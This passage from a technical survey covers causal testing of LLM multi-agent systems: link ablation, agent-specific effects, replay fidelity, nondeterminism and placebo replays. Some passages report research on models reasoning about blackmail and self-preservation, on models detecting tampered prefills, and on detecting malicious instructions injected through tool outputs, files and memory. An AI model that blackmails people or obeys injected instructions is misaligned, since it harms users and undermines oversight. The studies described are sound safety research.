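Li, He and colleagues, in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, removed links instead. Their method, E2-Explainer, blocks a single link, reruns the team and compares the results with those of the intact graph. Each link e gets two scores:

task score = max(0, Q(G) − Q(G without e))

stability score = max(0, H(G without e) − H(G)) / log 5

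Q is the average result over five runs, such as the fraction of runs that gave the right answer. H is the entropy of the five final answers, which is 0 if they all mean the same thing and log 5 if they all differ in meaning. The link's overall score is 0.8 times the task score plus 0.2 times the stability score.

The paper calls this measure "Granger-style" because it tests whether the information on a link improves the result. A Granger test analyses records of what happened, whereas Li and colleagues cut the link and ran the team again with the same agents, prompts and other links. Because this is an intervention, a common cause of two agents' outputs cannot produce a false effect, which makes it a stronger kind of evidence than a Granger test provides.

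Random variation can still produce false effects because the method counts negative differences as zero. If a team answers a question correctly half the time with or without a link, comparing five runs with the link to five without it gives the link an average task score of about 0.12.

Testing every link by cutting it and rerunning the team takes a lot of computation, so E2-Explainer does this for only 40 questions per benchmark, then trains a small network to predict which links and agents to keep. At the default setting, it removes about a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. On graphs from four existing design methods, this reduced token use by 20–26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

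Most of the token savings came from removing agents. On graphs from one of these methods, removing three quarters of the links but no agents reduced token use by only 5%, while average accuracy went from 89.6% to 90.1%. Many of the links were evidently unnecessary for these benchmarks, which are mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. But the choice of links seems to matter, since most random removals lowered accuracy.

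Removing one link at a time can miss the importance of links that carry the same information. Suppose the writer needs the battery price, which appears in both the notes and the recommendation. Cutting either link leaves the report unchanged, so both links score zero, although cutting both would ruin the report. A program that discards the lowest-scoring links could discard both. A zero score shows only that the team could do without the link while all the others were working.

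Li and colleagues say they did not test combinations of links because there are too many. A graph with 10 links has 1,023 possible sets to cut. They did test the final reduced graphs as a whole, which can show that cutting some combination of links did harm, but not which links were in that combination.

### Effects that travel through chosen agents

When agents act repeatedly, an early action may matter mainly because of how another agent responds to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines the part of an action's effect that comes through the responses of a chosen agent or group of agents. In its main example, an AI program recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the program recommended treatment C and the patient died, but the patient would probably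 have survived if the program had recommended treatment E. That could be because E is the better treatment, or because recommending E would have prompted the clinician to override the program.

The clinician-specific effect compares what happened with a mixture of two cases:

1. In the actual case, the program recommends C, and the patient dies.
2. In the alternative case, the program recommends E, and the clinician, the program and the patient's condition all respond.
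3. In the mixed case, the program recommends C and repeats its actual later recommendations, but the clinician does whatever the clinician would have done in the alternative case.

clinician-specific effect = P(survival in the mixed case) − P(survival in the actual case)

Both probabilities take into account what is known about the actual case, so the probability for the actual case is 0 if the patient died. In a one-round workflow, the average version of this measure is the usual indirect effect. In the bus example, if we treat the report as the outcome rather than as an agent's action, the analyst-specific effect of correcting the notes is 0.30.

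When there are several rounds, the clinician-specific effect can differ from a measure that follows fixed paths through the causal graph. For example, a clinician might ignore the program's recommendations but take over whenever the patient becomes critical. The program's choice of treatment can affect whether the patient becomes critical, and so whether the clinician takes over. A path-based measure that counts only the clinician's reaction to the recommendation would be zero, but the clinician-specific effect includes the takeover because the patient's condition is allowed to change in the alternative case.

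In general, even unlimited experiments cannot determine an agent-specific effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes the rule used in the proof. The problem arises when a variable has to transmit the effect along one path while keeping the value it would have had without the change along another.

For example, suppose the analyst sends its recommendation to both a reviewer and the writer, and the reviewer forwards what it received to the writer. To isolate the effect that correcting the notes has through the reviewer, the reviewer must receive the recommendation the analyst would make from right notes, while the writer must receive directly the one it would make from wrong notes. Suppose the writer asks a person for help whenever the two versions disagree. If the analyst is right 90% of the time with right notes and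 30% with wrong notes, the two versions could disagree in anywhere from 60% to 80% of cases. More experiments can't narrow this range, as with the counterfactual question about a single council's report.

Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with two assumptions. All the random inputs must be independent of one another, and every variable must satisfy noise monotonicity. The latter means that its possible values can be ranked so that, for the same direct causes, a higher random input never gives a lower-ranked value:

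if u₁ < u₂, then f(causes, u₁) ≤ f(causes, u₂)

If "wrong" ranks below "right" for the analyst, any random input that gives a right recommendation from wrong notes also gives one from right notes. The two versions then disagree in exactly 60% of cases. The researchers show that a model with this property can match any pattern of records in their setting, so records alone cannot refute the assumption. In one of their simulations, using the wrong ranking led to substantial errors. The messages a language model could write have no natural ranking, so an engineer would have to reduce them to categories such as "buy" and "wait".

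A less demanding option is to measure a different effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes "interventional" effects, which replace the response an individual would have given with a random draw from a group's responses. An engineer can easily do this with agents by collecting 100 recommendations based on right notes and giving a random one to each writer that has wrong notes. The resulting direct and indirect effects add up to an "overall effect", which can differ from the total effect because the random draw breaks any link between the recommendation and other features of the run.

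In the sepsis simulations, the researchers examined alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician mostly trusted the program, nearly 40% of the program's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. When the clinician always followed the program, the average clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as expected, but a path-based measure stayed positive. The agents were not language models, and they chose from short lists of treatments.

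A follow-up, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), splits an action's total effect into the effect through all later decisions and the effect through the environment. The split has the same form as Pearl's relation, with one part defined by the reverse change. In one simulated case, a different action by the clinician would have raised the chance of success by 0.82, of which 0.374 came from later decisions and 0.446 from changes in the patient's condition. The effects through individual agents do not add up to their joint effect either. The sum of the clinician-specific and program-specific effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

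The follow-up also includes a language model that plans deliveries for two simulated actors. When the researchers made one actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner told it to deliver the object to a different place. Yet the method attributed all of the effect that passed through agents to that actor, and none to the planner. This is because the planner can affect the result only through the actors' moves, and the comparison fixes all of those. An orchestrator that only writes instructions for other agents would also get zero, even if its instructions decided everything. Agent-specific effects are therefore better suited to finding which agents' actions carried an effect into the outside world than to finding which agent persuaded the others.

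## What must hold for such a test to be meaningful?

Suppose an engineer tosses a coin before each run of the bus workflow and pastes corrected notes into the analyst's context if it lands heads. The coin has nothing to do with the terrain, so the runs with and without the correction will contain about the same share of hilly towns. Randomising this way removes confounding of the notes but solves none of the seven problems below, which concern what the engineer changes, what else changes with it, and how the engineer measures the result. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) similarly states that restarting a system from a saved state with one factor changed allows a controlled comparison but does not by itself establish a causal effect.

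### The change is well defined

"Correct notes" could mean many texts. One version might give the right battery price in a table, while another might add that an earlier figure was wrong. Suppose the analyst makes the right recommendation in 70% of runs with the table and 90% with the correction. The effect of "correct notes" has no single value until the engineer decides which versions count and how often to use each.

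Removing information is ambiguous too, because an agent may supply it again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this in single models reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. When they replaced a sentence and let the model continue, the same idea often came back later. When they measured importance by a single replacement, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important, while those about self-preservation had almost no effect. Similarly, an analyst agent could look up a price that an engineer had cut from the notes, so cutting the price is a different intervention from ensuring that the analyst never sees it.

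To find out how much the wording matters, an engineer can write ten versions of the correct notes, assign them to runs at random and compare the results. If the results differ widely between versions, the average is still meaningful, but only for those ten texts. An engineer who asks the researcher agent to write correct notes, instead of pasting them in, also has to check that the agent did so.

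### Only the intended path changes

The new message should differ from the old one only in the feature under study. Its length, position, format and stated author should stay the same, and the edit should not reach other agents through shared memory.

A message's stated author can by itself strongly affect how a model responds. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and text labelled as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Relabelling raised the model's rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. If the researcher's notes normally arrive as a tool result and the engineer pastes in the corrected notes as a user message, the test changes both the price and the stated author.

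Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured how often a receiver's answers change for reasons unrelated to a message's content. In their main experiments, a helper agent writes background knowledge for a multiple-choice question, and a receiver agent reads it and answers. The researchers also ran the receiver with two inputs that carry no information about the answer. In one, it got no message, but each answer option moved down one position. In the other, it got a message the helper had written for a different question. The table shows how many of the receiver's answers differed from those it gave alone, after matching the moved options to their original letters:

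| Agents | Benchmark | Real message | Another question's message | Options rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | OpenBookQA | 45.7% | 28.7% | 75.2% |
| Small models | ARC-Challenge | 48.5% | 29.8% | 69.9% |
| Medium models | OpenBookQA | 23.5% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Medium models | ARC-Challenge | 17.4% | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Large models | OpenBookQA | 9.7% | 9.2% | 18.5% |
| Large models | ARC-Challenge | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
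| Large models | MMLU-Pro | 21.2% | 20.3% | 34.6% |

Rotating the options changed between 6.69% and 75.20% of answers, and using a message from another question changed between 4.01% and 29.77%. None of these changes came from random variation, because the models always chose the most likely token and an unchanged rerun reproduced every answer. Even the "large" models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so stronger agents may change their answers less often.

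For the large models on OpenBookQA, adding the helper's message changed 72 of 742 answers, while adding an irrelevant message changed 68. Without the irrelevant message as a control, the 72 changes would have looked like good evidence that the receiver used the helper's knowledge. The number of changed answers shows that the receiver is sensitive to its input, but provides little evidence about whether the content of the message mattered.

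The direction of the changes is more informative. The real message turned 46 wrong answers into right ones and 18 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 28. The irrelevant message corrected 31 answers and spoiled 24, a net gain of 7, so the content of the real message evidently helped. The two messages may have changed the answers to different questions, so subtracting 68 from 72 doesn't show that the content affected only four answers.

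Another common argument that messages contain something useful has the same weakness. It compares the receiver's score with that of a hypothetical perfect judge, who sees the receiver's answers with and without messages and always picks a right one if there is one. The judge can score higher even when the messages are uninformative, because any change to a wrong answer has some chance of making it right, and the judge ignores the changes that do harm. When Li and colleagues replaced the real changes with equally frequent changes from the two uninformative inputs, the judge still got a median of 76% of the original gain.

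A message test needs to compare the real message with a control message that has the same length, format, position and stated author. Zhang and Emu's test with messages from different problems used this design. To check for leaks through shared memory, an engineer can compare what every agent has read in the two conditions up to the point of the change. Only the receiver's context should differ.

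### The other agents' mechanisms stay the same

A language model is the same function whatever text it reads, so a strange message does not literally change the analyst's mechanism. But engineers usually describe notes in broader terms, such as "right" or "wrong", and the mechanism can change when described that way. If the analyst notices that someone has tampered with the notes and ignores them, the test is weak evidence of how it responds to the researcher's ordinary mistakes.

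The best evidence comes from single models reading altered versions of their own output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted text into each model's output that argued for the option it usually rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9% and 35% of these insertions as not its own, depending on where the text went, and it never disowned its own text. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign.

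Style mismatches mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while conflicts with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. An engineer who checks only whether a model flags tampering would miss many cases where it returns to its usual answer.

These rates may not carry over to messages from other agents, since the analyst can't compare the researcher's notes with its own preferences or style. But software that pastes notes into an analyst's context could leave other signs of tampering. In one test, the software added hidden tags to another model's messages when reloading them, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue.

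Asking the analyst whether it noticed anything may be unreliable, because models can be biased towards answering yes to such questions. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) observes models' unprompted reactions for this reason. Another check is to paste the researcher's original notes back in with the same software. If the analyst then behaves differently than in untouched runs, the pasting itself has an effect.

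A suspicious reaction is a problem if it would not occur in normal use, such as when the analyst rejects a wrong price because of a stray tag. If the analyst rejects the price because its own search found a different one, the reaction is part of how the system handles errors.

### The replacement could occur in the system

A change can be clear and still produce a message the sender would never write. Macar and colleagues call a replacement "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and "off-policy" otherwise. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into models' reasoning about blackmail and whistleblowing. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or a different run of the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose those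 with the intended meaning.

Off-policy sentences generally had little effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the off-policy sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the on-policy ones. The models often ignored sentences that did not fit or quickly overrode them. An engineer who tested a handwritten message from one agent to another could similarly underestimate how much the sender's real messages matter, although this experiment did not involve a second agent.

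In the bus workflow, the engineer could run the researcher 100 times on the same question and keep the notes with the right battery price. If none of them has the right price, the engineer who pastes it in is testing a redesigned system. The engineer might want the result of that test before replacing the search tool.

Keeping replacements plausible can conflict with changing only one thing. Notes that the researcher got right without editing might also cite better sources or sound more confident, so using them would test all these differences together. Editing only the price avoids this, but the notes might then contain a total cost that doesn't match the new price. If both kinds of test show a similar effect, neither problem is likely to be large.

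### The earlier state is truly restored

Replaying a failed run from the middle requires restoring everything that could affect what happens next. With several agents, this includes each agent's private context, undelivered messages, files, web pages and the internal state of every tool. *Trace2Eval* (2026) notes that traces from real use include tool outputs, but not complete snapshots of the user's files and environment. Its method rebuilds both, repeats the recorded tool calls and has a language model score how closely the new results match the recorded ones.

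Simulated environments allow stricter checks. *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats every recorded action of a single agent and confirms that each result matches byte for byte before changing anything. *ControlScope* (2026) compares tool calls, their results and the final files.

Passing such checks does not guarantee that the state is the same. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in which a single agent used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. They required the printed output, the databases and the final test results to match the originals. With the recorded settings, 42 runs passed, and 68 passed when they also reset the random number generator before every step. Most of the extra failures came from harmless differences in text about when login tokens expired. But in four runs, the databases differed even though the output and test results matched.

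One run passed every check with both methods, but the two restored copies contained different login tokens. The researchers then ran the same extra program in each copy. The program logged out of the current session and tried to edit a playlist with an earlier token. Only one copy accepted the edit. Anyone testing a change to an agent's behaviour at that point could have wrongly attributed a difference between the copies to the agent.

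Restored copies must also be compared with the original run, because they can agree with one another and still differ from it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Five copies of each state, restored with the same random seed, always agreed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed all the differences. The final grade never differed, so comparing only outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

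To check that a run has been restored correctly, the engineer should restore it without editing anything and compare it with the original. Hosted language models may not reproduce their outputs exactly, in which case the engineer has to compare many continuations and allow for sampling noise. If the edited and unedited runs both start from the same slightly wrong state, the comparison between them is still fair, but it describes a slightly different situation from the one in which the original run failed.

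### Runs do not affect one another

Experiments usually assume that the treatment one unit receives does not affect another unit's outcome. The units might be runs, agents or accounts on a website. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference.

In the earlier example with right and wrong notes, correcting the notes raised the share of right reports from 25% to 90.5%. Suppose all runs save their notes in one shared folder, and the agents in 40% of the uncorrected runs pick up corrected notes from another run. The share of right reports in the uncorrected group then rises to 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 90.5% = 51.2%. The measured effect drops from 65.5 points to 39.3, even though the engineer assigned the corrections at random.

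Giving each run its own folder, cache and database prevents runs from affecting each other. To test this separation, the engineer can vary the share of runs that get corrected notes. The results of uncorrected runs should stay the same whether 10% or 90% of the other runs get the correction.

Separation is impossible when the interactions are part of what the experiment studies, as on a social network. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, describe how quickly the problem grows. If each of n accounts can be treated or untreated, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments, and every account could have a different outcome under each. Researchers first reduce this number by specifying which accounts can affect which others. They then decide how to summarise the treatment of an account's neighbours, for example by the share who are treated. With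 this summary, they can write the outcome of account i as:

Yᵢ(z, e) = Aᵢ(z) + Bᵢ(e) + z × Cᵢ(e)

Here z is 1 if the account is treated and 0 otherwise, and e summarises its neighbours' treatment. The three terms cover the account's own treatment, spillover from its neighbours, and the interaction between the two.

Even with the right network, some effects are hard to estimate. Suppose each account has ten neighbours and a coin toss decides whether each account is treated. To compare treating everyone with treating no one, we would want accounts that are treated along with all their neighbours, but on average only 1 in 2,048 will be. Karwa and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about outcomes, the sample needed for such comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of neighbours. Designs that use the network, for example by assigning treatment to whole clusters, can need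 much smaller samples. It is also much easier to estimate the average effect of treating one account while coin tosses decide who else is treated.

On an open platform, the experimenter may not know the network or which accounts are people. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) simulated a dating platform with 200 users, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, half as humans and half as bots. In each round, users saw four discussion threads and could reply to, like or skip each one. The treatment replaced one thread with a story about a couple who had met on the platform.

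Showing the story to everyone raised the humans' engagement by 0.505 actions per round and lowered the bots' by 0.418. These effects mostly cancelled, leaving an average effect of +0.043, so a platform that could not tell humans from bots would probably conclude that the story did almost nothing. This cancellation could happen without interference, but the simulation also had interference. Threads with more replies were more likely to appear in other users' feeds, so treated users could affect what untreated users saw.

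The method assumes that the platform has estimated how likely each user is to be human, for instance with a classifier. It groups users by this probability and by how often they received the treatment. It then fits an equation for how each group's average engagement changes over time and uses that equation to predict the effect on a group consisting only of humans. With a fairly accurate classifier, the estimates were off by 0.037 on average, while five simpler methods estimated an effect near zero.

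The method requires random treatment, a large population, probabilities that are right on average, and interactions that follow a particular equation. The simulation is also a favourable test because its prompts told the simulated humans that success stories motivate them and told the bots that positive posts seem naive. It shows how opposite effects can cancel, but it does not show that real people and bots respond this way.

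### The outcome measure does not respond to the change itself

Suppose a language model grades the writer's report after reading the researcher's notes. Correcting the notes could then change the grade even if the report stays the same, because the grade can depend on whether the two agree. The engineer can test for this by keeping the report fixed and changing only the notes shown to the grader. A safer design is to hide the notes from the grader.

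Shah prefers fixed rules to model judges because judges add noise. Noise that is the same in both conditions makes an effect harder to detect, but a grader that responds to the change can make an effect appear when there is none.

Fixed rules for reading answers can also record a change when the receiver's choice is the same. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the receiver skipped messages that consisted of the helper's internal numerical state. Skipping them changed 11 of 1,047 answers (1.1%) under the researchers' own rules and 5.2% under another set. The second set rejected some clear answers because the text of the chosen option contained strings such as "tan", which the software took for mathematics. Such rules can therefore record a false change if a message makes the receiver quote the option's text instead of giving only its letter. Scoring the outputs with two independent sets of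 rules and reading the outputs on which they disagree would expose the problem.

A measure can also detect events more reliably in one condition than in the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied which routes carry malicious instructions that lead agents to act unsafely. They could identify the first moment an agent saw the instructions in 96.65% of cases when an online service delivered them, but in only 69.31% when the instructions came through local files, memory or tool descriptions. A comparison of how often each route led to unsafe actions would therefore partly reflect how often the researchers could find the exposure.

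A rule that checks only the task's requirements has the opposite weakness, because it can miss changes to what a later agent might read. The four AppWorld runs with different databases had the same test results.

### Should the tools respond to the change?

Suppose the corrected notes lead the analyst to run a web search it didn't run originally. The engineer can either give the analyst the results recorded in the original run or carry out the new search.

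Returning the recorded search results holds them fixed, so the test measures a controlled direct effect of the notes. *AgentSentry* (2026) uses this design to detect malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It reuses the stored output, masks the user's request and has a single agent choose its next action again, without carrying it out. It then repeats the test with a cleaned version of the output. If the agent chooses a harmful action even without the user's request, but not with the cleaned output, the tool's output is probably responsible.

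The drawback of this control is that recorded results may not fit the new situation. The analyst might ask about loans and receive an answer about charging stations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a similar mismatch that arises when an engineer corrects what an agent has read but leaves the environment as the original mistake left it. If the wrong notes had already led another agent to order buses, correcting the notes without cancelling the order creates a combination that would probably never occur. To measure the total effect of the researcher's mistake, the engineer has to restart from before the mistake or correct both the notes and the consequences of the mistake.

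*ReplayRCA* and *ControlScope* let their simulated tools respond to the agent's new actions. This is more realistic, but the measured effect then includes everything the tools do afterwards. With real tools, a web page may have changed since the original run, and a repeated action could send a second email or place a second order. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason. For searches, a stored copy of the web is a useful compromise because it can handle new queries without changing between runs.

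An engineer can also run both versions. Suppose correcting the notes raises the share of right recommendations from 30% to 90% when the search tool responds, but only from 30% to 70% with the recorded results. Then 20 points of the 60-point gain depend on the analyst getting new search results. The 60-point gain is the relevant figure if the council wants to know what would have happened with a better researcher, and the 40-point gain is relevant if the engineer wants to know how well the analyst uses the notes themselves.

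## How is an effect told apart from the models' randomness?

Suppose the bus workflow has produced a bad report. An engineer restores the run to the point just before the analyst's turn, pastes in corrected notes and gets a good report. The correction may be the reason, but the old notes might also have led to a good report on a second try.

### Why reruns differ

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how one different token can lead to a different search query or tool call and so change the rest of the run. An engineer who controls the sampler can repeat its draws by fixing the random seed, but web pages can still change between runs and tool calls can still time out.

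Turning sampling off doesn't guarantee identical outputs either. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

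The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. A different order slightly changes the rounding. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this can change which token ranks highest when two have nearly equal scores. Every later token then builds on a different text, so the model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines used software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this software took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26. Customers of a hosted model usually can't switch to this software.

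In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much multi-agent systems vary at temperature zero. They collected 536 failed runs of web tasks from three software frameworks and reran each task three times. A rerun reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, and all three reruns did so for 41% of the failures. When they replayed the recorded outputs up to a chosen point and ran the system live only from there, these figures rose to 81% and 52%.

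Most of the reruns that departed from the original failure must have failed in some other way. When the researchers restarted the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, they succeeded within three attempts on at most 6.9% of the failures. Changing one suspicious step mid-run repaired 20% of the failures in a single attempt. These two figures do not show how much of the 20% was due to chance, because the restarts also discarded everything the agents had done before that step.

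### Retrying every step

Luck becomes a bigger problem when an engineer tries many possible repairs. Suppose a failed run has ten steps, and restarting from any of them succeeds by luck 20% of the time. If the engineer retries each step once, the chance that at least one retry succeeds is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

On average, two of the ten steps will appear to "fix" the run, although none of the retries corrected anything.

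Repeating each retry helps, but less than one might expect. If the engineer reruns every step five times and accepts a step when at least three reruns succeed, a given step has a 5.8% chance of passing by luck. With ten steps, the chance that at least one passes by luck is still 45%, and with 50 steps, which is not many for a team of agents, it is 95%.

A good safeguard is to use one set of reruns to choose a repair and a new set to measure its effect. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, did this with a single agent that performs household tasks in a text-based simulator. For each of 30 failed runs, Zhang selected, from four candidate steps, the one where the agent had been least confident, and used one set of reruns to pick the best of four alternative actions there. In a second, independent set, the chosen action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over repeating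 the original action (95% interval 0.6 to 20.6, adjusted for several comparisons).

This is evidence that the new actions helped, but not that low confidence identified the right steps. Choosing a step at random and then picking an action in the same way did only 3.3 points worse, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3.

### How many reruns are enough?

Suppose the workflow succeeds in 30% of reruns without a change and 50% with corrected notes. The engineer runs each condition, or arm, n times and compares the two success rates. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far the measured effect typically falls from the true one, is:

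standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = √(0.46/n)

With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is about 30 points, larger than the true effect of 20 points. In 36% of such experiments, the corrected notes would do no better than the old ones. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 0.46/0.05² = 184 runs per arm, and even then a 95% interval would extend about 10 points in each direction.

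Zhang could distinguish few effects from the models' randomness, even with many reruns. The study took 172 steps from the household tasks and compared the original action at each step with the average of four alternatives. It reran each action 16 times, then repeated the full set, for a total of 27,520 reruns. In the second set, only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero, and the typical interval was 59 points wide.

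The effect sizes from the two sets of reruns correlated fairly well, at 0.74, but the rankings of the steps correlated at only 0.33. If an engineer ranks the steps of a run by measured effect, a few large effects may be real while much of the order below them is noise.

### Redrawing one step at a time

*Causal Agent Replay*, Shah's method for a single agent, uses the model's randomness to look for the cause of a failure. It does this with one of its five operations, which samples an action again from the same model. Shah calls this operation the null intervention because only the sample changes.

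To test step k, the program keeps all the earlier steps, redraws step k, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run. The complication is that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose that in the failed bus run the notes were fine, but the analyst misread them, which happens 40% of the time with such notes. The writer always repeats the recommendation. Then:

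| First step redrawn | Later steps also redrawn | Bad reports |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | Recommendation, report | 40% |
| Recommendation | Report | 40% |
| Report | None | 100% |

Redrawing either the notes or the recommendation lowers the rate of bad reports by 60 percentage points compared with the original run. The effect of redrawing the notes appears to come only from the analyst running again.

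Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In the example, that step is the recommendation. Once the analyst has written it, redrawing the rest of the run can't prevent a bad report.

Another solution is to subtract neighbouring rows. Redrawing from the recommendation keeps the original notes, so it is the right comparison for redrawing the notes. The differences are 0 points for the notes, 60 for the recommendation and 0 for the report. According to *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026), the training method VinePPO scores an agent's steps with such differences. The disadvantage is that every difference contains the noise of two estimates.

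The point-of-commitment rule finds the last chance to rescue a run, which may come after the mistake. If the writer noticed the analyst's error in 10% of draws, redrawing the report would have a small effect. An engineer with few reruns would miss this effect and blame the analyst, while one with many reruns would detect it and blame the writer. Redrawing also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the analyst always misread notes like these, every redraw would end in a bad report and no step would seem to matter. To find such a mistake, the engineer has to replace the recommendation with a different one.

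Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step model in which the middle step determined the outcome, and the rule picked that step. The test shows that the calculation works when the cause is simple and known, but it doesn't show how often the rule is right about real agents. For failures that need two mistakes at once, Shah uses a separate method based on Shapley values, which divide credit among several steps.

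### Placebo replays

Replacing an action raises the same problem as redrawing one, since the agent gets another chance at everything that follows. *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs, deals with this by using a placebo replay. The program restores the run to just before step t, executes the agent's original action again and lets the agent continue. It does the same with the proposed replacement, and the score is the difference in success rates:

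causal repair = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here a′ is the replacement, aₜ is the original action, and Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 otherwise. Each arm has k = 5 continuations. The placebo accounts for the agent's chance of recovering without help and for any effect of restarting.

In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed to send a satisfactory email. Several diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five after the placebo, for a causal repair of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five after the placebo, so its score was −60. This change probably did harm, but without the placebo it would have looked merely useless. The placebo has to start from the same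 step as the replacement, because the chance of recovery can depend on where the run restarts.

The benchmark's post-hoc track gave 13 models the full record of 62 runs, including the fact that each had failed. In each run, a single agent had done simulated office work for an online shop, and the models could replace one of its actions. Grok 4.7 had the best result, +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and the lowest result was +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence about which model is best.

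Repeating the original action (the placebo) at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Continuations succeeded more often after DeepSeek V4 Pro's replacements (53.2%) than after Claude Opus 5.5's (45.5%). But DeepSeek had chosen steps from which the agents more often recovered anyway. With the placebo subtracted, the two models' causal repair scores were almost equal, at +42.3 for DeepSeek and +42.9 for Claude.

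These results cover only failures that rarely become successes by chance when replayed, because the researchers selected runs in two stages. Of 124 clean failures on a first attempt, they kept the 78 that the agent repeated in at least one of two further attempts. They then ran five placebo replays from just before each run's first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the 62 runs in which at most one replay succeeded. This selection leaves more room for a repair to show an effect, but it excludes intermittent failures, so the average effect of a repair across all failures could be quite different.

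Intermittent failures may become more important as agents improve. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, the agent repeated only three failures from 210 first attempts. Placebo replays of those three succeeded 60% to 80% of the time, so none qualified.

Calibration with five replays is also imprecise, because a run with a 50% chance of recovering would still pass 19% of the time. The selected failures had recovered in 3.5% of the calibration replays, compared with 27.7% of the later replays from random steps. Some of this gap probably comes from selecting runs that happened to recover rarely during calibration, and some from restarting at different steps.

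The placebo design also works for several agents. The engineer sends the original message again instead of the replacement and lets all the later agents respond.

### One run or the average?

Causal repair is an average over repeated runs, so it can't show whether this council would have received a good report if the battery price had been right. To answer that counterfactual question, we have to decide which parts of the original run's randomness to keep.

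A coupling is a rule for linking the random draws in two versions of a run. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a coupling that Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues later applied to language models. It works as follows if we treat each possible recommendation as a single token:

1. The model gives each option a probability p.
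2. The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each option and converts it into noise, g = −log(−log u). This noise follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution.
3. The software picks the option with the highest value of log p + g. Over many draws, each option wins exactly as often as its probability p requires.
4. The engineer corrects the notes, and the model computes new probabilities p′.
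5. The software keeps the old noise and picks the option with the highest value of log p′ + g.

For example:

| Option | p | g | log p + g | p′ | log p′ + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.29 | 0.3 | −0.80 |
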